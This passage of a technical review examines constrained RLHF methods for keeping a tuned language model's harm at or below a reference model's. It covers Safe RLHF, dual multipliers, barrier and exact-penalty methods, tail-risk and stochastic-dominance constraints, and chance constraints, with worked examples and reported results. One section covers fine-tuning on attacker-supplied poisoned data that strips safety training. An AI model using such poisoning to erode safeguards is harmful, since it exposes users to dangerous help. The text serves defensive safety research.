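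After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca. Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons by human raters put the model 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with the weight on harm fixed in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising, because in theory a constrained problem like this has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right fixed weight. Perhaps the right weight lay between the values they tried. The path of training may also have mattered, since an adaptive $\lambda$ stops pushing harm down once the model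 is within its limit. The comparison does show the practical advantage of Safe RLHF, which is that the developer sets a limit on harm and doesn't have to search for a weight.

### A limit taken from the reference model

Safe RLHF's threshold is a number on the cost model's scale. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in every round, so a threshold of −3 in the second round and −3 in the third need not stand for the same level of harm. To require instead that the tuned model be no worse than its reference, a developer replaces the fixed threshold with the reference model's estimated cost plus the margin:

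$$\hat\tau=\hat J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\varepsilon .$$

Before training, the developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them with the same cost model that training will use, and averages the scores. The update for $\lambda$ becomes

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\hat J_C(\pi_\theta)-\hat J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\varepsilon\big),$$

and the rest of the method stays as it was. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the constraint in this form. They score safety instead of harm and require the tuned model to beat the reference by $b$, so their $b$ is $-\varepsilon$. They also point out that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, since any fixed threshold is some distance from the reference model's score.

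A limit taken from Alpaca would still have been far more lenient than the limits Dai and colleagues set. Much of the drop to 2.45% must be due to their stricter limits.

### The best policy for a given λ

For any fixed $\lambda$, one can write down the policy that training is aiming for. The objective on a prompt $x$ is the average of $r-\lambda c$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost scores of a response. The policy that maximises it is

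$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. So the best policy is $\pi_\lambda$, which is the reference model with the probabilities of helpful responses raised, those of harmful responses lowered, and all of them rescaled to sum to 1. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the one in the KL penalty. Measuring harm against a different model would change only the threshold.

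Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta=1$. The reference model refuses with probability 0.5 (reward 0, cost 0), helps carefully with probability 0.4 (reward 1, cost 0), and gives harmful help with probability 0.1 (reward 2, cost 1). The average cost is the share of harmful responses, so with a zero margin the limit is the reference model's 10%. Before rescaling, the weights of the three responses are $0.5$, $0.4e\approx1.09$ and $0.1e^{2-\lambda}$, respectively.

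| | Refusal | Careful help | Harmful help | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 |
| λ = 0 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 1.10 |
| λ = 1.2 | 27.6% | 60.1% | 12.3% | 0.85 |
| λ = 1.43 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 10.0% | 0.82 |
| λ = 3 | 30.8% | 66.9% | 2.3% | 0.71 |

Training on helpfulness alone triples the rate of harm, because the harmful answer earns the highest reward. A multiplier of $\lambda = 1.43$ brings the rate back to 10% and still keeps the average reward well above the reference model's, mostly because careful help replaces refusals. But the rate of harm is sensitive to $\lambda$. Lowering it by a sixth, to 1.2, raises the rate to almost a quarter above the reference model's.

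Safe RLHF's updates lead to a slightly different policy because Dai and colleagues divide the scores, but not the KL penalty, by $1+\lambda$. The exponent becomes $(r-\lambda c)/((1+\lambda)\beta)$. In the example, the right multiplier is then about 1.51, and no multiplier can reduce harm below 3.9%. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used, this minimum would be negligible.

### When the constraint holds exactly

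The right $\lambda$ is the one that minimises the dual function, which is the value of the objective under the best policy for each $\lambda$:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\ln \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-\tau)}{\beta}\right).$$

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Its slope at $\lambda$ is $\tau-J_C(\pi_\lambda)$. If the minimum is at a positive $\lambda$, the slope there is zero and the average cost equals the limit exactly. If the minimum is at $\lambda=0$, the model is within the limit without any penalty. In the example, $D(\lambda)=\ln(0.5+0.4e+0.1e^{2-\lambda})+0.1\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda\approx1.43$.

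Huang and colleagues noticed that the dual function depends only on the reference model's responses and their scores, so a developer can find $\lambda$ before training anything. They drew 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, computed the best $\lambda$ for eight margins, and trained one model per margin. The margins ranged from allowing safety to fall by 1.4 points on the cost model's scale to requiring a gain of 5.4. The measured safety gains were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints. This is good evidence that the formula describes real training fairly well, but the approach is limited because a model that nearly satisfies its constraint may well be violating it.

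The estimate of $\lambda$ is reliable only if the sample includes the harmful responses that tuning could make common. Suppose that in the worked example harmful help had a reference probability of only 1 in 10,000 and $\beta$ was 0.1. With $\lambda=0$, the exponential would multiply that probability by $e^{20}$, and harmful help would make up about 85% of the tuned policy's responses. Yet 128 samples from the reference model would contain no harmful help almost 99% of the time, and when they didn't, the estimate of $\lambda$ would not account for it.

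The exact result assumes that training can reach every possible policy and that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The second condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. When the margin is zero, the reference model meets the constraint only with equality, so some other policy must be strictly less harmful than the reference model.

Among all possible policies, there is nearly always one that is less harmful than the reference model. If the reference model sometimes gives a more harmful answer to a prompt and sometimes a less harmful one, shifting a little probability toward the less harmful answer is enough. In the example, a policy with 51% refusals and 9% harmful help would be enough. A developer training an actual network needs a setting of its weights that is less harmful than the reference, which is a stronger requirement. One way to look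 for such a setting is to train briefly on the cost score alone and measure the result. With a positive margin $\varepsilon$, the developer doesn't need to search, because the reference model itself satisfies the constraint with $\varepsilon$ to spare.

Theoretical guarantees also get weaker as the room to spare shrinks. For example, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses a standard bound under which the best $\lambda$ is at most a difference in reward divided by that room. The bound grows as the room shrinks, but the actual multiplier may stay much smaller. Suppose harmful help in the worked example had a reference probability of 0.1%, and the probability of careful help rose to make up the difference. The zero-margin constraint would then leave at most a tenth of a percentage point to spare, but the right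 $\lambda$ would be 1.38, hardly lower than before.

### What goes wrong in practice

A network can't set the probability of every response to every prompt separately, because these probabilities all depend on the same weights. In an extreme case, training might be able to reach only two models. Model A has an average reward of 0.5 and responds harmfully 5% of the time, and Model B has an average reward of 1 and responds harmfully 20% of the time. If the limit is 10%, A is the right choice because only A meets it. But B has the higher penalised reward whenever $\lambda$ is below 3.33. Training then selects B, and $\lambda$ rises because B exceeds the limit. Once $\lambda$ passes 3.33, training selects A, and $\lambda$ falls because A is under the limit, until B has the higher penalised reward again. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of the dual function, 0.67, and the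 best reward that either model can achieve within the limit, 0.5.

A large network is far more flexible than this, and recent theory relates the gap to that flexibility. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, show that methods based on the dual function can find the best constrained model up to a parametrisation gap, which measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. The result assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by more than a multiple of that gap. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies the method to models that write database queries, has a similar theorem, in which the duality gap is zero if the parametrisation gap is zero, even though training the network is not a convex problem. Neither result gives the size of the gap for a particular network.

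Even with a perfectly flexible network, $\lambda$ may never settle. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give a simple example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. One player chooses $x$ to raise the product $\sigma xy$ while another chooses $y$ to lower it, and both take small gradient steps at the same time. The solution is $x=y=0$, but every step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the point $(x,y)$ spirals outwards and is about 145 times further from the solution after 1,000 steps. The KL penalty should dampen such swings in a language model, but Li and colleagues argue that the usual guarantees still cover only the average over training.

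That average can hide a large violation. Suppose that in the worked example $\lambda$ keeps swinging between 0.9 and 2.4. The rate of harm then swings between 15.9% and 4.0%, and averages almost exactly 10%. A developer who stops training when $\lambda$ is near 0.9 deploys a model about 1.6 times as harmful as the reference, even though the average over the run met the target.

Sampling noise adds to this. If the true rate of harm is 10%, the measured rate in a batch of 256 responses has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so $\lambda$ often moves in the wrong direction. The moving average in Safe RLHF smooths out these errors, but it includes costs from earlier versions of the model, so it lags behind when harm is rising quickly. An error in the threshold is worse because it doesn't average out. If the developer estimates the reference model's rate of harm from 1,000 responses and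 gets 11% when the true rate is 10%, training will steer towards 11% however long it runs.

Finally, training usually stops before the updates have converged. If the multiplier is rising toward 1.43 and the model has adapted to a value of 1.2, its rate of harm is 12.3%. Developers may have a good reason to stop early. Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from different steps of a run, using learned scores and human ratings on a small test set, to find a model that had trained enough but had not begun to exploit errors in the reward and cost models. However, $\lambda$ may not have settled at a checkpoint chosen this way. In at least one later trial, models trained with Safe RLHF failed to meet strict cost limits.

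### What the convergence proofs cover

Much recent theory tries to show that the alternating updates reach a good model. Liu and colleagues prove convergence rates for two algorithms that learn directly from human comparisons, without a reward or cost model. After $T$ updates, the average shortfall in helpfulness and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for the first algorithm and $1/T^{1/4}$ for the second, apart from errors due to limited feedback and to cutting conversations short. Halving the part of the error that shrinks therefore takes four times as many updates with the first algorithm and sixteen times as many with the second.

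The bound on harm has the form

$$\mathbb E\left[\,b-\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}V_g(\pi_t)\right]_+\le\ \text{a quantity that shrinks with } T,$$

where $V_g$ measures harmlessness, $b$ is its required minimum, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The sum runs over all the policies in the training run, so a very safe one can make up for a harmful one, just as in the swing between 15.9% and 4.0%. The proofs also assume a separate parameter for every combination of situation and action, and a known formula linking people's judgements to the underlying scores. The faster algorithm needs human comparisons for every such combination at every update. Liu and colleagues tested both on an artificial problem with ten situations and four actions, for which this is feasible. For a language model it isn't, because the number of possible responses is astronomical.

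Li and colleagues aim for a guarantee on the last model instead of the average. Their method, which they call optimistic, makes each update twice. The first update predicts the next policy and multiplier from the latest available values. The second starts from the same point but uses the predictions in place of the old values. This counteracts the spiral because the policy and the multiplier each adjust to where the other is heading. When training can reach every policy, the last one converges to the solution. With an actual network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on estimation errors and the network's limits.

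This is a better match for deployment, where users get one model and not an average of many. But a final model in a neighbourhood of the best solution can still exceed the limit, because the constraint usually holds with equality at that solution and even a small error can violate it. A developer could leave some room by training with a stricter limit, though it is hard to say how much stricter without knowing the size of the neighbourhood.

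### Keeping every model in training within the limit

Models from the middle of a training run may also matter, because a developer may deploy one or show its responses to annotators. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training to satisfy the constraint, including the slightly altered copies that its method uses to find out which changes help.

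They replace the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. If $m(\theta)$ is the distance between the model's harm and the limit, training maximises

$$J_R(\pi_\theta)+\eta\ln m(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The gradient of the second term is $\eta\nabla m/m$, so the push away from the limit grows as the distance shrinks. Since the true distance is unknown, Chen and colleagues use a cautious estimate from human judgements, one that is too high only with small probability. They then choose each step so that the model can lose at most half of its remaining distance. If the estimates at each update are wrong with probability at most $\delta$, every policy in a run of $T$ updates stays within the limit with probability at least $1-T\delta$. For 95% confidence over 300 updates, $\delta$ has to be about 0.00017.

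In one test they adjusted eight parameters attached to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and simulated the human judgements with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. Under a Lagrangian method from Liu and colleagues, 43.5% of the models produced during training broke the constraint, the worst by 0.51 on the safety scale. No model broke it in three runs of the barrier method, and the closest stayed 0.025 inside the limit. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 under the barrier method, compared with 2.94 under the Lagrangian method. Part of that difference came from breaking the constraint, since the Lagrangian models that stayed within it averaged 2.86.

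Of the training methods here, this one comes closest to a certificate, because its guarantee has an explicit failure probability and covers the actual models. But at the batch sizes in this test, a full run of 300 updates takes about 157 million simulated judgements to train just eight parameters. In the theory, part of the required number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that part by 32. The proof also relies on conditions that a developer can't easily check in a large network, such as known limits on how sharply its behaviour changes with its weights.

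With a zero margin, training can't start from the reference model. The method requires a starting model strictly within the limit, but the reference model is exactly on it, where $m$ is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A developer would need either a positive margin or a starting model already known to be less harmful than the reference.

### Fixed penalties and "certifiable" safety

Another way to avoid a swinging multiplier is to fix the penalty and apply it only to violations. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train the model to maximise

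$$J_R(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\pi_\theta)-\tau,\,0\},$$

together with the usual KL penalty. Unlike the Lagrangian, this objective gives no credit for being safer than the limit. In the worked example, a fixed $\lambda$ of 1.2 again leaves 12.3% harmful responses. But any value above 1.43 gives exactly 10%, whereas the ordinary penalty with $\lambda=2$ would push harm down to 5.9% and give up some reward to do so. The developer no longer has to find the right multiplier, only one that is large enough. For this reason it is called an exact penalty.

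Pandit and colleagues prove that a model which maximises this objective, without the KL term, exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The best penalised model must score at least as well on the objective as the best model within the limit, which incurs no penalty. The penalised model's penalty therefore can't be larger than the reward it gains by exceeding the limit, and that gain is at most $R_{\max}$ if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. (The theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, for which this argument needs twice the $\lambda$.) In the worked example, the theorem's bound gives a $\lambda$ of 200 for keeping the excess to one percentage point, although 1.43 is enough. Such a large penalty could make training unstable, because it switches on abruptly whenever the estimated cost crosses the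 limit.

For a constraint relative to the reference model, the same reasoning gives a more useful bound. The reference model pays no penalty and has zero KL divergence from itself. So if the tuned model's penalised objective is at least as high as the reference model's, then

$$\max\{\Delta(\theta)-\varepsilon,\,0\}\le\frac{J_R(\pi_\theta)-J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\lambda}.$$

This requires only that training find a model that scores higher than the reference model on the penalised objective, not the best possible model. If the average reward has risen by 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 50, the harm difference can exceed the margin by at most half a percentage point. These quantities are all true averages over the prompt distribution. The developer has only estimates of them, and would still need to test whether the objective has really improved.

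Pandit and colleagues use "certifiable" to refer to their theorem about the optimum of the penalised problem. The theorem has no sample size or failure probability, and it takes the cost model's scores as given. It limits average cost, so individual responses may still be harmful. It is therefore not a certificate in the statistical sense, which would have to cover the model that training actually produced. Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their trained model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But they trained it with a moderate $\lambda$ and without using $R_{\max}$, so even the theorem's bound may not apply to it.

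## Constraining the tail and single prompts as well as the average

The training methods described so far limit a model's average cost, so many small improvements can offset a few serious failures. Counting harmful responses can also miss such failures. Suppose ten prompts are equally common, each model gives one response to each prompt, and a response is harmful if its cost is above zero.

| | Cost on eight prompts | Cost on the other two | Average cost | Harmful responses | Average of the worst fifth |
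|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2 | 1 | −1.4 | 20% | 1 |
| Tuned model | −3 | 5 | −1.4 | 20% | 5 |

A tuned model can match the reference model on average harm score and on the share of harmful responses, and so pass a test that allows no increase in either, while giving working instructions for an attack on two prompts where the reference gave only a vague outline. Similarly, when several responses are sampled for a single prompt, one can become much more harmful without raising either measure for that prompt.

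### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of its responses still had a positive cost.

RePO replaces each cost $C$ with $\max\{C,0\}$. A safe response then counts as zero however safe it is, so it can't offset a harmful one. The weight on this penalty grows as long as the model produces harmful responses, up to a cap, and never falls. With RePO, 91.5% of the Llama model's responses were safe according to the cost model, compared with 76.7% under Safe RLHF. The cost model overestimated safety for both methods, but RePO still scored higher when judged by GPT-4, which had no part in the training, with 68.6% of responses rated safe compared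 with 45.9%.

RePO aims for a model with no harmful responses at all. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so training can approach this target but not strictly reach it. The target also makes no reference to another model. A relative version of the same idea would be

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{C_\theta,0\}\big]\le\mathbb E\big[\max\{C_{\mathrm{ref}},0\}\big]+\varepsilon,$$

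where $C_\theta$ and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the costs of random responses from the tuned model and the reference. In the example the left side is 1.0 and the right side is 0.2 plus the margin, so the tuned model fails. But this is still an average, and a single response with a cost of 5 could replace five responses with a cost of 1.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' costs at every level of severity. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses quantiles. The quantile $Q_\theta(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of the tuned model's responses, pooled across all prompts, do not exceed. In the example, the reference model's quantiles are −2 up to $q=0.8$ and 1 above that.

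The tuned model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if

$$Q_\theta(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Equivalently, for every cost threshold, the tuned model exceeds it no more often than the reference model does. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. By convention the larger distribution dominates, so the reference model's costs dominate those of a safer model. Careless annotation that stretches or squeezes the cost scale doesn't affect the condition, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the costs also preserves the order of the quantiles.

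Dominance is a demanding condition, and many pairs of models are not comparable in this way. In the example, the tuned model is better at the lower quantiles and worse at the upper ones. A developer can instead summarise the distribution in one number that gives more weight to the worst responses. A spectral risk measure does this with a weight function $w$ that never decreases and integrates to 1:

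$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq .$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 10 on quantiles above 0.9 and zero elsewhere gives the average cost of the worst tenth of responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $w(q)=2q$, the risk in the example is −0.92 for the reference model and −0.12 for the tuned model, although their average costs are equal. If one model's costs are stochastically smaller than another's, its risk is no higher under any spectral risk measure.

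### What RAD's constraint leaves out

To see what RAD requires, it helps to separate the quantiles that improve from those that get worse. The total gain and the total added harm are

$$G_w(\theta)=\int_0^1 w(q)\max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),0\}\,dq,$$

$$H_w(\theta)=\int_0^1 w(q)\max\{Q_\theta(q)-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q),0\}\,dq,$$

and the change in spectral risk is the difference between them:

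$$\rho_w(C_\theta)-\rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}})=H_w(\theta)-G_w(\theta).$$

RAD maximises average reward minus the usual KL penalty, subject to

$$G_w(\theta)\ge\kappa .$$

This requires a total improvement of at least $\kappa$ over the quantiles that improve and doesn't limit how much the others worsen. In the example with equal weights, $G$ and $H$ are both 0.8, so the tuned model satisfies the constraint for any $\kappa$ up to 0.8. It would still satisfy it if the cost on the two dangerous prompts were 50 instead of 5, even though its average cost would then be 7.6. Taken literally, RAD's constraint therefore allows a model to be worse than the reference on average, so it is not a stronger form of the average constraint.

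The training procedure has the same gap. At each step, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses, estimate the quantiles of their costs, and work out which quantiles are contributing to the gain. Each response then earns a bonus for every contributing quantile at or above its own cost, multiplied by a $\lambda$ that rises while the gain is below $\kappa$. In the example, a response with a cost of −3 earns a bonus of $0.8\lambda$. A response with a cost of 5 earns nothing, and neither does one with a cost of 50. Training thus favours low-cost responses over high-cost ones, but once a quantile is worse than the reference model's, the bonus doesn't depend on how much worse. (To make the gain differentiable, they solve a smoothed version of the problem of matching one set of costs to the other, which blurs these steps slightly.)

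Chittepu and colleagues prove that spectral risk falls by $\kappa$ if $H_w$ is zero, which would close the gap. They write that $H_w$ typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report only the difference $G_w-H_w$, which can be large and positive while some quantiles get worse.

A constraint that does forbid worsening would put the limit on the other integral:

$$\int_0^1\max\{Q_\theta(q)-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q),0\}\,dq\le\varepsilon .$$

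With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the dominance condition. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the average cost can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ and the average of the worst tenth by at most $10\varepsilon$. The reference model always satisfies this constraint, so it is a valid fallback. It fails RAD's constraint for any positive $\kappa$, because its gain over itself is zero. The integral is never negative, so no model can satisfy the constraint strictly when $\varepsilon=0$, and the exact results for Lagrange multipliers require strict satisfaction. In practice a developer would need a small positive $\varepsilon$, and could add RAD's constraint if they also wanted some improvement.

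### How RAD performed

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Alpaca instructions and used the result as the reference model. They applied RAD with seven weight functions and three random seeds for each, setting $\kappa=10$. Since the reference's average cost was close to zero, they gave Safe RLHF a comparable cost limit of −10. The table shows three of the variants. The exponential variant weights the worst responses about 20 times as heavily as the best. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests not used in training, and the researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which of two responses was less harmful.

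| Method | Safe responses (cost model) | HarmBench against the reference: better / tie / worse | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: better / tie / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 67.1 / 7.8 / 25.1% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 72.9 / 15.7 / 11.4% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 74.7 / 12.6 / 12.7% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 68.1 / 20.4 / 11.5% | |

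The reference model gave safe responses 55% of the time, and every method made it much safer. Weighting the tail seems to have helped, since the variant trained only on the worst tenth had a lower cost in that tenth than Safe RLHF, though its average cost was higher. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, and the judge found its response more harmful than the reference model's on a quarter of the HarmBench prompts. Some of these differences would occur even between two samples from the same model, so not all are real deteriorations, but the share is about twice as high as for the other methods in the table.

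The advantage over Safe RLHF is modest and may not come entirely from the constraint. Results vary between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 17 points in the HarmBench comparisons. RAD also used REINFORCE instead of PPO for reinforcement learning. Because both methods had to lower costs by about 10, the experiment is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer only required the model to be no worse than the reference.

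RAD enforces a minimum total gain over the reference, but only approximately and on the training samples. It encourages lower costs at the other quantiles. It doesn't certify any of this, because the paper has no test with a stated failure probability. Such a test is possible, since *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applied significance tests for stochastic dominance to language models, with toxic output as one of the risks. It also tested second-order dominance, a weaker condition. For costs, this requires the average of the worst tenth, the worst fifth and every other worst share to be no higher than the reference's, which is enough to keep every spectral risk measure from rising.

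### Harm that moves between prompts

Even full dominance does not prevent the tuned model from becoming more harmful on individual prompts. In the example, the tuned model could become safe on the two dangerous prompts (cost −2) and harmful on two others (cost 1). Its costs would have the same distribution as the reference model's, so dominance would hold even though the tuned model may now help with weapons instead of fraud.

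Changes like this are common when developers update models, at least for correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. On one set of short programming tasks, the study compared five pairs of versions. In each pair, the older version solved between 121 and 296 of the tasks analysed, and the newer one failed 17 to 40 of those. Both versions always output the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the failures. Sheng and Lu did not measure harm, but there is little reason to expect refusals to be more stable.

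Pooling costs over prompts also makes the comparison depend again on where the cost model sets zero for each prompt. Suppose the reference model has costs of 0 and 3 on two prompts, and the tuned model has costs of 3 and 0. The two pooled distributions are identical. If another cost model, fitted to the same comparisons, scores every response to the second prompt 10 higher, the reference model has costs of 0 and 13 and the tuned model has costs of 3 and 10, so neither distribution dominates the other. The difference in average cost is zero under both cost models. A developer who compares pooled quantiles therefore needs a cost model trained on safety labels as well as comparisons.

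One alternative is to look at each prompt's tail separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that maximises the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt, so that good responses to other prompts can't displace them from the tail. But this method doesn't limit harm relative to a reference model.

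### Limiting how many safe answers become less likely

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do compare the tuned model with the reference one example at a time. They start with a set of prompts $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i$, and measure how much less likely fine-tuning has made that answer:

$$\ell_i(\theta)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

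A chance constraint limits how often something may go wrong. Here it requires that at most a share $a$ of the $n$ examples degrade by more than a threshold $t$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\ell_i(\theta)>t\}\le a .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It jumps from one to the other, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below it and require

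$$g(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{1+k(\ell_i(\theta)-t),\,0\}-a\le 0 .$$

Any model that satisfies this also satisfies the chance constraint. Their main settings were $t=0.1$, $k=10$ and $a=0.05$. With these numbers the ramp simplifies to $\max\{10\,\ell_i,0\}$, and the whole constraint becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{\ell_i(\theta),0\}\le 0.005 .$$

So in the experiments the chance constraint in effect limited average degradation, and examples that improved could not offset examples that got worse. This is RePO's idea applied relative to a reference model. The limit is strict for most examples, since a degradation of 0.1 makes the whole answer about 10% less likely, but it does not protect every example. The total degradation allowed over the 5,000 safety examples is 25, and a single example could account for all of it, which would make its safe answer about 70 billion times less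 likely.

The method then corrects each training step. Let $\nabla f$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task, so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla f$. Entesari and Fazlyab look for the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g\cdot d\le -b\,g(\theta),$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. If $-\nabla f$ already does, they leave it alone. Otherwise they use

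$$d=-\nabla f-\mu\nabla g,\qquad \mu=\frac{b\,g(\theta)-\nabla g\cdot\nabla f}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The method sets $b$ to one over the learning rate. To a first approximation, a step can then take the model up to the constraint's limit but not past it, and if the model is already over the limit, the step must bring it back. The correction $\mu$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the method computes it afresh at each step instead of adjusting it gradually. A training step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

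This would keep the constraint satisfied if steps were small and $g$ and its gradient were exact. The experiments estimated both from only ten safety examples per step. If 5% of all examples were over the threshold, a batch of ten would contain none of them about 60% of the time. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the step separately for each weight, so the model does not move exactly in the corrected direction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the constraint to allow for sampling noise, which makes violations rarer but does not specify how likely they are.

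### Results on poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on fine-tuning data that an attacker might supply. They first trained three open models on 5,000 safe answers and used the resulting models as references. They then fine-tuned these models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with harmful answers and the rest from an ordinary task. The hardest task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each cell below gives the share of responses to 700 held-out prompts that an automatic classifier judged harmful, followed by the accuracy on GSM8K.

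| Model | Before safety training | Reference | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% / 28.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% / 38.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 18.5% | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to the reference's level in all three cases, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. The smallest model was much less accurate with the constraint, at 26.7% instead of 63.3%. Two other defences kept that model about as safe, but their accuracy was below 14%, lower than the reference's. The constraint reduced accuracy much less on easier tasks. On sentiment classification of film reviews, the constrained 4B model reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its harm rate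 was 34.0%.

These tests can't establish that the tuned models are no worse than their references. With 700 prompts, a harm rate of 35% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so noise could easily produce a rise from 35.0% to 36.0%, or hide a larger one. The results for that model also had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three seeds. When Entesari and Fazlyab reduced the share of harmful examples to 25%, the constrained model's harm rate was 40.4%, which is 5.4 points above the reference. That gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, even if the two models' errors were independent.

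The tail also got worse in some cases. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of harmful responses barely changed, but the classifier's 90th-percentile harm probability rose on all three tasks, including from 0.78 to 0.86 on the maths task. That probability measures how confident the classifier is that a response is harmful, not how severe the harm is.

The reference models were a weak standard. Training on safe answers made harmful responses more common, by 11 points for the 9B model and 23 for the Llama model, perhaps because it displaced some of the refusals that the original developers had trained in. The constrained 9B model is close to its reference, but it is more harmful and has lower measured accuracy in maths than the model Entesari and Fazlyab started with.

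A more basic limitation is that the constraint scores fixed safe answers rather than the model's own responses. Any single answer has a tiny probability, which can stay the same while nearly everything else the model might write changes. Suppose the safe answer in the dataset has a probability of one in a million, other safe answers make up about 90% of responses, and harmful ones make up 10%. If fine-tuning raises the harmful share to 50% but leaves the listed answer at one in a million, the measured degradation $\ell_i$ is zero.

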